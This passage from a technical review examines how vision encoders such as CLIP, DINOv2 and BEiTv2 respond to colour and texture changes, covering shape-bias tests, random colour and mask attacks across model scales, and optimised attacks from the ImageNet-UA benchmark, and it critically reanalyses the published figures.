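Colour jitter does not appear to have erased colour from DINOv2, whose embeddings represent colour about as well as CLIP's. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compared eleven encoders by how well their embeddings agree with the graded structure of human colour perception. The base DINOv2 model scored 0.576 and the base CLIP model 0.563, with overlapping confidence intervals, while the large SigLIP model, which is also trained on captions, scored 0.476. These scores rule out a simple division into caption models that keep colour and image-only models that discard it, although agreement declines through the layers of DINOv2, which fits a partial loss of colour.

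Models rank differently under other measures, two of which *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) summarises. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements over 93 colours, and only CLIP models matched the fine structure of those judgements. Ehab and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest colour difference that each of more than 50 encoders can register and found weak agreement with human thresholds in every encoder family.

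An encoder can also record colour without depending on it to recognise objects. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one property from frozen features, on CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and two other encoders. The probes could recover an object's usual colour even when the picture was greyscale or showed the object in a false colour. Most plausibly, the features still identified the object, and its usual colour was linked to that identity. The finding does not establish whether a classifier built on the same features would still choose the right label.

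CLIP matches colour words to images less reliably than its training would suggest. *ColorFoil* (Samin, Ahmed and Rafee, 2024) tested seven vision-language models on captions with wrong colours, and CLIP and its variants did much worse than ViLT and BridgeTower. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) tested CLIP on 440,000 generated images of a plain shape on a plain background, using eleven basic colours. CLIP named the shape's colour correctly 83% of the time when both shape and background were colourful, but only 0.15% of the time when the shape was black, white or grey on a colourful background. In the second case, it almost always named the background's colour instead.

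Written words also override colour. Arias and colleagues gave CLIP a Stroop test, using colour names printed on white in a colour other than the one named. CLIP answered with the written word for 81% of the images and with the ink colour for 17%. On coloured backgrounds, the share of ink-colour answers fell to 2%.

Arias and colleagues also looked for the causes inside CLIP. They found that the hues its colour-sensitive units prefer closely follow the distribution of hues in ImageNet (a correlation of 0.965), and they attribute this to initial training on ImageNet. This is a mistake, because Radford and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch without ImageNet weights. The correlation may instead arise because Arias and colleagues used ImageNet pictures to find out what each unit responds to.

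Naming a colour and recognising an object in the wrong colour are different tasks, but zero-shot classification connects them. The prompt "a photo of a red fox" contains the word "red", so turning the fox green plausibly moves the image's embedding away from the prompt's. A linear head on the same encoder doesn't use a text prompt, though it can still learn from labelled photographs that red foxes are orange.

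### Shape against texture

The standard measure of reliance on texture is the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a different one, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. The model's answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias ignores the answers that match neither:

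$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

A model that gives 10 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 85 other answers has a shape bias of 0.67 (10 of 15), although it identified the shape in only a tenth of the images.

The figures below come from Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, and from Tu and colleagues.

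| Subject | Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, original recipe | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 million Flickr images, self-supervised | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with randomly replaced textures | 0.81 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | zero-shot | 0.575 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | zero-shot | 0.473 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 80 million pairs, zero-shot | 0.63 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 80 million pairs, zero-shot | 0.54 |

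CLIP's shape bias lies between that of ImageNet-trained models and that of people. Gavrikov and Keuper note that earlier studies, including Google's report on ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, associated more training data with a higher shape bias. As a counterexample, they cite the ResNet-50 trained on 100 million Flickr images, which has the same shape bias as the ImageNet baseline. The CLIP models trained on a similar number of images, 80 million LAION image-text pairs, have a far higher shape bias. This suggests that the captions are responsible, and Tu and colleagues also suspect the image-text objective. They found a marked shape bias in CLIP models with convolutional encoders too, so the transformer architecture cannot be the whole explanation.

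The resolution at which a model processes an image also seems to affect its shape bias. A model such as ViT-B/32 divides the image into square patches, and the number after the slash is the length of each patch's side in pixels. In both CLIP pairs in the table, the model with the larger patches has the higher shape bias, perhaps because coarse patches blur fine texture. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet at two resolutions, and the higher resolution always gave the lower shape bias.

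Fine-tuning itself also lowers shape bias, but the method makes a large difference:

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet labels | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss | 0.561 | 0.448 |
| CoOp, which learns the prompt | 0.549 | 0.472 |
| Tip-Adapter, which adds a small module | 0.579 | 0.487 |

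Contrastive fine-tuning, which matches images with class descriptions, preserved most of the shape bias, but ordinary fine-tuning with bare labels did not. Both used the same ImageNet training set, so the images alone cannot explain the drop. CoOp and Tip-Adapter leave the image encoder unchanged, so their results are less surprising.

### Removing a cue instead of replacing it

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test overstates the role of texture. Style transfer carries over colour and small pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture across the background, so the image contains more texture cue than shape cue. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

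Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local parts such as ears and paws. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a set of networks sorted 800 pictures into 16 everyday categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

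| Subject | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet, pretrained on 300 million images | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
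| DeiT-B, ImageNet-1K only | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 depends most on local shape. Burgert and colleagues say that CLIP comes closest to people in every condition and credit vision-language training, although their own figures put EfficientNet slightly closer when colour is missing. DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet-1K, trails CLIP by no more than three points in any column. The two ResNet-50s, which differ only in training recipe, are 34 points apart on local shape. The training recipe therefore accounts for far more of the variation in these results than captions or web-scale data do.

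The CLIP row is also somewhat uncertain. The appendix lists two strong augmentations, RandAugment and Mixup, in this model's training settings, whereas OpenAI described using only a random crop. It also gives an ImageNet accuracy of about 78%, while Wang and colleagues measured 66.9% for zero-shot CLIP of this size. The listed settings may be wrong, or the checkpoint may be a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet.

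The task also affects the results. Telling a dog from an aeroplane requires little texture information, and Burgert and colleagues chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence. After smoothing, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with 79.5% on the 16 categories. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on aerial images depended more on texture.

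For an attack, a model's response to misleading evidence matters most. Greyscale removes the fox's orange, while a hue rotation makes it green, which may be evidence for something else. Likewise, a model might recognise objects without texture but still be misled when the texture is wrong. Despite its flaws, the cue-conflict test is closer to an attacker's situation in this respect.

### Photographs with unusual colours and textures

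ImageNet-X lets researchers examine colour and texture in unedited photographs. Its annotators labelled ImageNet's validation images with 16 factors describing how a picture differs from typical examples of its class, such as an unusual pose or colour. Tu and colleagues measured effective robustness for one factor at a time, with accuracy on all of ImageNet-X as the baseline. They focused on ten factors. *Supplementary for A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2023), published with the conference version of their study, gives the sample sizes for these factors.

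| Factor | Images | Zero-shot CLIP against other models at equal overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 16,080 | worse |
| Background | 15,441 | similar |
| Pattern | 6,571 | no advantage reported |
| Color | 6,476 | better |
| Smaller | 1,473 | better |
| Shape | 696 | better |
| Partial view | 678 | worse |
| Subcategory | 614 | better |
| Texture | 286 | better |
| Larger | 157 | better |

CLIP is thus better on six of the ten factors, including colour and texture, but the six cover only a fifth of the images. Part of the advantage also follows from the method. Overall accuracy is an average of the factor accuracies $a_f$, weighted by each factor's share $w_f$ of the images, so for two models with equal overall accuracy

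$$\sum_f w_f\,\big(a_f^{\text{CLIP}}-a_f^{\text{other}}\big)=0$$

CLIP does worse on pose than an equally accurate model, and pose makes up a third of the images, so CLIP must do better on something else. The comparison shows that a smaller share of CLIP's errors involves unusual colours, not that CLIP makes fewer errors in total.

The texture result is also imprecise. With 286 images, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, compared with about one point for colour.

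The source of the training images matters more than their number. CLIP models trained on LAION and those trained on WIT, OpenAI's own collection, follow different trends. LAION models do better on unusual shapes, and WIT models on backgrounds and poses. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all lie on the same trend, so the larger sets add no resistance to any factor beyond what the models' overall accuracy predicts. This agrees with Taori's subsampling result. Changing the prompts had no effect on factor-level robustness either.

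Tu and colleagues speculate that training augmentations might explain CLIP's uneven robustness. This is unlikely for the WIT models, because random cropping was the only augmentation used to train them. Cropping should also help with partial views, yet CLIP does worse on those.

### Does shape bias predict resistance to attack?

Some evidence connects shape bias with resistance to pixel attacks. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that networks trained on attacked images rely more on shape than standard networks do. They were also more accurate on silhouettes and on pictures with replaced textures. Pixel attacks tend to alter fine detail, so a network that learns to resist them may have to rely on coarser features such as outlines.

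Training on attacked images raises shape bias, but raising shape bias by other means doesn't necessarily protect a model. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet alone and differing only in training method. Among the versions trained on attacked images, resistance to an optimised pixel attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the others, shape bias had no significant correlation with resistance to the attack. It correlated moderately with accuracy on a group of tests made up of renditions, sketches and images with replaced textures. Across all 48, models with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

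Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when the study kept the architecture fixed. Comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models rarely have that control. The study's only optimised attack works on pixels, so the study does not show whether shape bias would help against an attack that searches over textures.

In each of the seven pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned at two resolutions, the model with the higher shape bias was more accurate on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces textures at random. The gains were small, between one and six points, and did not grow with the difference in shape bias. The largest difference, 0.12, came with a gain of one point.

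The link between shape bias and robustness to texture changes does not hold across model families. In Wang's benchmark, CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder kept a smaller share of its accuracy on Stylized ImageNet than the standard ResNet-50 did, even though CLIP models generally have a higher shape bias. This is possible because the shape bias score counts only answers that match an image's shape or texture, chosen from a short list of categories, while Stylized ImageNet requires the correct one of 1,000 classes. CLIP can therefore choose shape over texture when it recognises either and still mislabel most of the images.

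## Random colour changes and pattern overlays across model scales

In September 2025, Zimmerli and colleagues published the broadest test of whether models trained on more images make fewer mistakes when someone recolours a picture. It covered 36 models whose listed training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The amount of training data made almost no difference to attack success rates for colour changes alone, although models with more training data had lower average rates across six categories of change.

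### Six categories of change

The first category has four separate changes to colour or tone. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the software picks one random setting from a fixed range and applies it before the model receives the image.

| Property | Effect on the picture | Range of the random setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | turns every colour around the wheel by the same angle | −180 to 180 degrees |
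| Saturation | multiplies saturation | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Contrast | multiplies pixel values | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Brightness | shifts pixel values | 0.3 to 1.7 |

The study calls these changes attacks, but they are random, not optimised. Many are mild. For example, one in ten of the random hue shifts is 18 degrees or less in either direction.

The published brightness formula adds a number between 0.3 and 1.7 to every pixel value, but the software probably subtracts 1 first, which gives a shift between −0.7 and 0.7. Without that subtraction, the change would always lighten the picture and often turn all of it white, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The software is also unlikely to multiply by the number, because that would be a milder version of the contrast change, and all 36 models have a higher ASR for brightness than for contrast. Even between −0.7 and 0.7, the strongest shifts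 turn much of a photograph plain black or white, and a person might not recognise the object either.

Two more categories lay a pattern over the picture, an idea borrowed from hCaptcha, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from bots. One uses a fixed pattern of circles at four opacities, from 50 to 140 out of 255. The other tiles the picture with polygons and has seven variants. The mask named 6-7-2, for example, has six-sided polygons, seven to each row and column, with two concentric shapes in each. At an opacity of 128, the mask and the picture contribute about equally to the pixels that the mask covers.

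Another category contains objects cut out of 2,055 photographs and placed on a black or randomly patterned background. The last two categories are the existing test sets ImageNet-C, which has 19 corruptions such as blur and frost at five strengths, and ImageNet-R, the set of renditions. The overall ASR is the plain average of the six category averages, so ImageNet-R alone has as much weight as the four colour changes together.

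### Ten points or one and a half

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted straight lines to the overall ASR, in per cent, using the logarithm of the number of training images $D$ or of the number of parameters $P$:

$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}D \qquad\qquad \text{ASR}=141.18-13.39\log_{10}P$$

A tenfold increase in data therefore goes with a fall of 3.16 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.39. They also fitted both at once:

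$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}P$$

The two formulas predict very different effects from adding data. Going from ImageNet-1K's 1.2 million images to a web collection of 2 billion multiplies the data by about 1,670, or 3.22 factors of ten. The data-only formula predicts that this increase produces a fall of $3.22\times 3.16\approx 10$ points, while the joint formula, with model size held fixed, predicts a fall of $3.22\times 0.46\approx 1.5$ points.

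The two formulas differ because of the 0.59 correlation between data and model size. Between their logarithms, which the fits use, it is about 0.65. In this set of models, ten times as much data goes with about 1.6 times as many parameters, which is 0.216 of a factor of ten. The data-only slope combines both effects:

$$0.46+0.216\times 12.53\approx 3.2$$

On the joint fit's account, then, about six sevenths of the apparent benefit of data is a benefit of model size.

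However, the joint fit can't establish this. The study uses principal component analysis to try to separate the two contributions, but this only rotates the axes before the fit, and ordinary regression on the published results gives practically the same coefficients. The regression also gives the 0.46 a standard error of about 1.6, which the study does not report. A tenfold increase in data could plausibly lower ASR by 3.7 points or raise it by 2.8, so the results do not rule out the data-only slope of 3.16.

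Neither formula explains much of the variation between models. Training-set size accounts for about 14% of it, parameter count for 29%, and the two together still for 29%. Six models have a listed training set of 1.2 million images, and their overall ASRs range from 22.0% for a large Swin transformer to 65.8% for ViT-MAE. That spread is more than four times the gain the data-only formula predicts from moving to 2 billion images. Excluding ViT-MAE, a frozen encoder with a linear head that classifies only 52.3% of unaltered images correctly, lowers the data slope from 3.2 to 2.2 points.

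A scaling law in the stricter sense comes from training many models of one design while deliberately varying size and data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) derived such laws for models trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images, varying model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic data. The 36 models of 2025 are ready-made and differ in much besides scale. A line fitted to their results can roughly predict how a typical released model will do, but it can't isolate the effect of another billion training images.

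Comparisons within one model family are more informative. Overall ASR was 27.1% with the smaller MetaCLIP training set and 24.3% with the larger one, a drop of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. For two small CLIP models trained on 413 million and 2 billion LAION pairs, the drop was 2.5 points per tenfold increase. Both results are closer to the data-only formula than to the joint one. Among the four DINOv2 models, which have the same listed training set, ASR falls by 13.1 points per tenfold increase in parameters, nearly the same as in the full set of models. Model size therefore probably matters more than the amount of data, but the joint formula's estimate of 0.46 for data looks too low for CLIP.

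### The benefit of data is mostly a benefit on renditions

The overall slope hides large differences between the six categories. The same straight-line fit, applied to the published results for one category at a time, gives these values:

| Category | Average ASR of the 36 models (%) | Fall in ASR per tenfold data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 8.0 | 0.1 |
| Circle masks | 49.0 | 1.3 |
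| Polygon masks | 45.2 | 3.6 |
| Objects on new backgrounds | 23.0 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 26.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 27.1 | 11.3 |
| All six | 29.7 | 3.2 |

ImageNet-R accounts for about 60% of the overall slope. It consists of renditions that artists and hobbyists made for their own reasons, whereas the other five datasets contain altered photographs. Web collections contain millions of renditions, so this part of the scaling law mostly repeats the earlier finding about natural distribution shift. Without ImageNet-R, a tenfold increase in data is associated with a fall of 1.5 points.

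For random colour changes, the line is practically flat, although the study describes it as a moderate decline. Even the 0.1-point decline depends on including ViT-MAE. Without it, colour ASR rises by 0.4 points per tenfold increase in data.

### A reversal between colour and renditions

Individual models show the same split. The table gives ASR in per cent for each colour change and for ImageNet-R. The four CLIP models are the ViT-L/14 models that Zimmerli and colleagues compare in detail.

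| Model | Listed training images | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 14.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 56.5 |
| BEiTv2-B | 1.2 million | 7.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 35.2 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP data | 400 million | 16.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP data | 2.5 billion | 14.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| CLIP, DFN data | 2 billion | 10.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
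| CLIP, EVA02 | 2 billion | 11.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| SigLIP 2, larger model | 22 billion | 6.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 17.9 |

Under hue rotation, the four CLIP models have ASRs of 10.8 to 16.1%, compared with 7.7% for BEiTv2-B, a transformer that has a fifth as many parameters and whose only listed training set is ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP models have lower ASRs (6.3 to 9.5%) than BEiTv2-B (35.2%). Taken at face value, these results mean that training on web data helps a model recognise renditions but not objects in the wrong colours.

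The "ImageNet-1K only" label is misleading, though. BEiTv2 itself processed only ImageNet pictures, but its training targets were derived from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. In *BEiT v2*, Peng, Dong and colleagues (2022) train the model to fill in hidden parts of a picture. A separate network, the tokenizer, first assigns each 16-by-16-pixel patch one of 8,192 codes. The main network then receives the picture with about 40% of the patches hidden and predicts their codes. The researchers trained the tokenizer so that a small decoder could use the codes alone to reconstruct the features that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 computes for the same picture.

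CLIP's influence probably doesn't explain the low hue ASR, because OpenAI's own CLIP models have much higher rates (17.0% for the ViT-L/14 and 27.5% for the ViT-B/32). Other parts of the BEiTv2 recipe are better candidates. Peng and colleagues compared patches that share a code and found that the codes tend not to depend on colour or lighting. They also used colour jitter in pretraining, then fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet labels with strong augmentation, which gave BEiTv2 a trained classification head. CLIP relied on prompts instead, some of which contain colour words. A fair test would use a version of BEiTv2 with an ImageNet-only teacher. Peng and colleagues trained one with the first DINO as teacher, which reached 84.4% on ImageNet, compared with 85.0% for the version with CLIP as teacher.

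The comparison also holds without BEiTv2. ResNet-50 has a hue ASR of 14.6%, the first DINO 13.2% and a small YOLO classifier 16.0%, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. The six CLIP ViT-L/14 models in the full set range from 10.8% to 17.0%, so they have no clear advantage under random hue changes, even though they are much larger and were trained on hundreds of times as many images. The large Swin transformer, at 7.2%, may not be another example, because its 86.6% accuracy on unaltered images suggests that it was pretrained on more than ImageNet-1K.

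Training on more labelled photographs does not help with colour either. A second BEiTv2-B, which was also fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, has a hue ASR of 7.9%, within sampling error of the first model's 7.7%. Its overall ASR is 5 points lower, but much of that drop comes from a few tests, such as objects on a smooth noise background, where ASR fell from 61.1% to 23.9%.

SigLIP 2 does well on both colour and renditions, so one does not have to come at the expense of the other. Its result also illustrates the weakness of ASR as a measure. The larger SigLIP 2 has a lower hue ASR than the larger SigLIP (6.3% against 8.5%), but it starts from 74.1% accuracy and SigLIP from 80.8%. After the hue change, SigLIP 2 still gets about 69% of all images right and SigLIP about 74%. (Both figures ignore wrong predictions that the change happens to correct.)

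### Which images and how many

DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, has the lowest overall attack success rate (ASR) at 10.3%, followed by DINOv2-L at 12.6%. The best caption-trained model is the larger SigLIP 2 at 15.6%, although its training set is at least 70 times as large as DINOv2's. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of images can matter more than the number of images.

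Selecting training images can mean choosing better images or choosing images closer to the test. Most of DINOv2's training images come from ImageNet or resemble it, and its results look like the effect of choosing images closer to the test. DINOv2-G has or ties for the lowest ASR in four of the five categories that alter ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, whose pictures are least like ImageNet's, 14 of the other 35 models do better. The study does not test DINOv2 on altered pictures from any other source, so it can't separate the two explanations.

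DINOv2 also shows that the flat trend for colour does not hold in every family. Its base model has a hue ASR of 4.3%, compared with 13.2% for the first DINO, which has nearly the same number of parameters. DINOv2 was trained on over a hundred times as many images, but its training also added a hidden-patch task, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Colour jitter alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since models of this type are usually trained with it.

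The four CLIP models in the table allow a cleaner comparison. The one trained on DFN-2B, a dataset that Apple selected with a filtering network, has a hue ASR of 10.8%, while the MetaCLIP model trained on slightly more data has 14.5%. This 3.7-point difference is more than twice the 1.6-point improvement from training MetaCLIP on six times as much data. The choice of training images therefore seems to matter more than their number for resistance to colour changes.

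The same filtering appears to make the DFN model more vulnerable to some masks. Its ASR is 87.7% under the most opaque circle mask and 79.0% under the 6-7-2 polygon mask, compared with 83.0% and 69.0% for the smaller MetaCLIP model. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, which is plausible but untested. EVA02 has the lowest overall ASR of the four, at 18.5%, which they credit to its mixture of two data sources. However, EVA02 comes from a separate project with its own encoder design and starting weights, so the mixture is only one of several differences.

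MetaCLIP improves by 3.5 points per factor of ten, slightly better than the trend across all 36 models, so the study's figures do not support its claim, for which it cites MetaCLIP, that scale without quality control brings minimal benefits. Separate lines fitted to the models with and without web-crawled data have almost the same slope, but ASR is about 7 points higher for the web-crawled group at any given dataset size. Extending the lines to an ASR of zero gives 263 trillion images without web-crawled data and 7.65 quadrillion with it. Both numbers are thousands of times larger than any dataset in the study and mainly show how shallow the slopes are.

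### Masks, people and retrained networks

An attacker who can choose the mask succeeds far more often than the averages suggest. Even DINOv2-G has an ASR of 26.6% under its worst mask, while the six CLIP ViT-L/14 models range from 69.8% to 87.7% and ResNet-50 reaches 99.6%. The worst mask tends to be the same across a model family, so an attacker who knows only that the target is a CLIP model could pick a nearly optimal mask.

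The six participants each labelled 25 pictures at every opacity of the 6-7-2 mask, as a check that people can still recognise the objects. The models chose from the same ten classes but were tested on a larger set of pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | No mask | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
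| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-50, retrained on masks | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |

People outperformed every model only at the highest opacity, although Zimmerli and colleagues state that they did so consistently. At opacity 64, three of the five models are more accurate than the participants, and at 96 the retrained ResNet-50 still is. With 150 human answers per level, the participants' 93.3% accuracy at the highest opacity has a margin of error of at least 4 points, so their 6-point lead over the best model is not very secure. The drops for CLIP and the ordinary ResNet-50 are well outside that margin, so they show that the mask fools models on pictures that people can recognise.

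The retrained ResNet-50 is one of three that the researchers fine-tuned for three epochs with masks on half of the training images. It was trained on a single mask, 3-4-2, in one colour scheme and at opacity 64, yet it also resists a different mask at twice the opacity. This kind of transfer was common. On masks made of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons, all three retrained networks had ASRs below 16%, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original network. Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

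The network trained on one colour scheme had a higher ASR when the masks appeared in either of two others. Two more networks, each trained on two schemes, had a lower ASR than the first on a scheme that was new to all three, but their ASR was still higher there than on the schemes they were trained on. The network trained on randomly varied masks did best, with an ASR 18 points lower than that of the other retrained networks on two masks whose shape and colours were both new. Varied training therefore reduces the vulnerability to new colours but doesn't remove it. The experiment tested only ResNet-50s and only one colour scheme that was new to all three networks. It also changed the colour of the overlay rather than the object, so it is indirect evidence about recoloured objects.

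### Newer models and a different measure

As of October 2026, there appears to be no replication of the 36-model comparison and no test of DINOv3 with hue changes or masks. The closest evidence on DINOv3 comes from ImageNet-C, where Siméoni and colleagues report that a linear head on its 7-billion-parameter encoder was the most robust of the models they compared. ImageNet-C includes brightness and contrast changes but no hue rotation. DINOv3 also has far more parameters than DINOv2 and was trained on far more data, so the result can't show which of these helped.

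Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders under nine changes, again including brightness and contrast but not hue. Instead of counting wrong labels, they measured how far a change moves the embedding. They applied each change at five evenly spaced settings and computed the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings:

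$$R=\min_{c}\,\max_{k}\,\lVert f(P(x,k))-c\rVert$$

Here $P(x,k)$ is image $x$ changed with setting $k$, $f$ is the encoder and $c$ is the centre of the ball. A radius of 0 means the embedding does not change, and a radius of 1 means the embeddings of the altered versions scatter evenly in all directions.

They judged all six encoders to be generally non-robust. In both of their CLIP pairs, the vision transformer had a smaller radius than a ResNet of similar size, for every change and every dataset. OpenAI trained all four encoders on the same 400 million image-text pairs, so the training data cannot explain the difference. The radius depends on the most extreme settings rather than the average one, so it is slightly closer to what an attacker would look for than a single random draw. It still covers only five preset strengths of one change at a time.

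## Optimised colour and texture attacks on pretrained models

A random hue rotation overturns only 2.1% of DINOv2-G's correct predictions, but the angle isn't chosen to make the model fail. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a search to find changes that cause errors. The paper's original version (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) averaged six attacks and tested only networks trained on ImageNet or the even smaller CIFAR-10. The results below come from the October 2023 version, whose benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has nineteen attacks and covers DINOv2 and one CLIP model.

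### Searching for the worst pattern

Each attack is a function $A(x,\delta)$ that takes an image $x$ and a set of adjustable values $\delta$, and returns an altered image. The attacker may use any $\delta$ whose size stays within a budget $\varepsilon$. The goal is to make the loss $\mathcal L$, which measures the model's error on the true label $y$, as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,y\big)$$

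(The published formula minimises the loss instead, which would help the model. It may be a leftover from the 2019 version, whose attacks minimised the loss for a chosen wrong class.)

Because $A$ is differentiable, the attacker can compute how a small change in each value of $\delta$ would affect the loss. The attacker starts from a random $\delta$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moving back to the nearest allowed $\delta$ whenever a step goes over budget. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method for L-infinity attacks, applied to the parameters of a pattern instead of to pixels.

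Eight of the nineteen attacks form the core of the benchmark and use 80 to 100 steps per image. UA2 is the mean accuracy over these eight, each at a medium budget $\varepsilon_A$:

$$\text{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\text{acc}(A,\varepsilon_A)$$

Four of the core attacks work mainly through colour or surface pattern.

| Attack | Change to the picture | What the search adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | overlays concentric waves, like the rings of a sawn log | the coordinates that generate the waves |
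| Glitch | greys the picture and cuts it into horizontal bars | how far each colour channel shifts within each bar |
| Kaleidoscope | overlays polygons in random colours | the colour inside each polygon and the lightness of its border pixels |
| Gabor | covers the picture with patches of fine stripes | the sparse grid of values that produces the patches |

The other four core attacks disturb the image's JPEG compression, warp it, pixelate it or add snow.

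None of these attacks would turn a red fox green or give it snakeskin. Two of the eleven additional attacks, HSV and Texture, come closer. HSV changes each pixel's hue, saturation and brightness, and smooths the changes so that neighbouring pixels change together. If the hue scale runs from 0 to 1, its medium budget of 0.03 is about 11 degrees, so the fox would still be orange. Texture whitens everything except the edges of objects, so it removes texture without adding a misleading one. Kaufmann and colleagues intend the additional attacks for tuning defences and testing new methods more fully, and their reported scores cover only the core eight.

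### DINOv2's lead and the polygons

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the mean over the four colour and texture attacks in the last column. ConvNeXt-V2 is a modern convolutional network.

| Model | Unaltered images | UA2 | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Gabor | Four-attack mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 86.1 | 27.7 | 39.7 | 17.7 | 46.2 | 29.9 | 33.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, with ImageNet-22K | 87.3 | 19.2 | 34.4 | 21.4 | 16.1 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
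| ConvNeXt-V2-H, ImageNet-1K | 86.3 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B, trained on L-infinity attacks | 76.8 | 25.8 | 47.2 | 13.8 | 8.1 | 19.5 | 22.2 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-1K | 85.3 | 15.2 | 24.6 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

DINOv2's mean across the four attacks is $(39.7+17.7+46.2+29.9)/4\approx 33.4$, almost ten points above the next model. Assuming the attacks never correct a wrong prediction, they still make about 61% of its correct predictions wrong on average.

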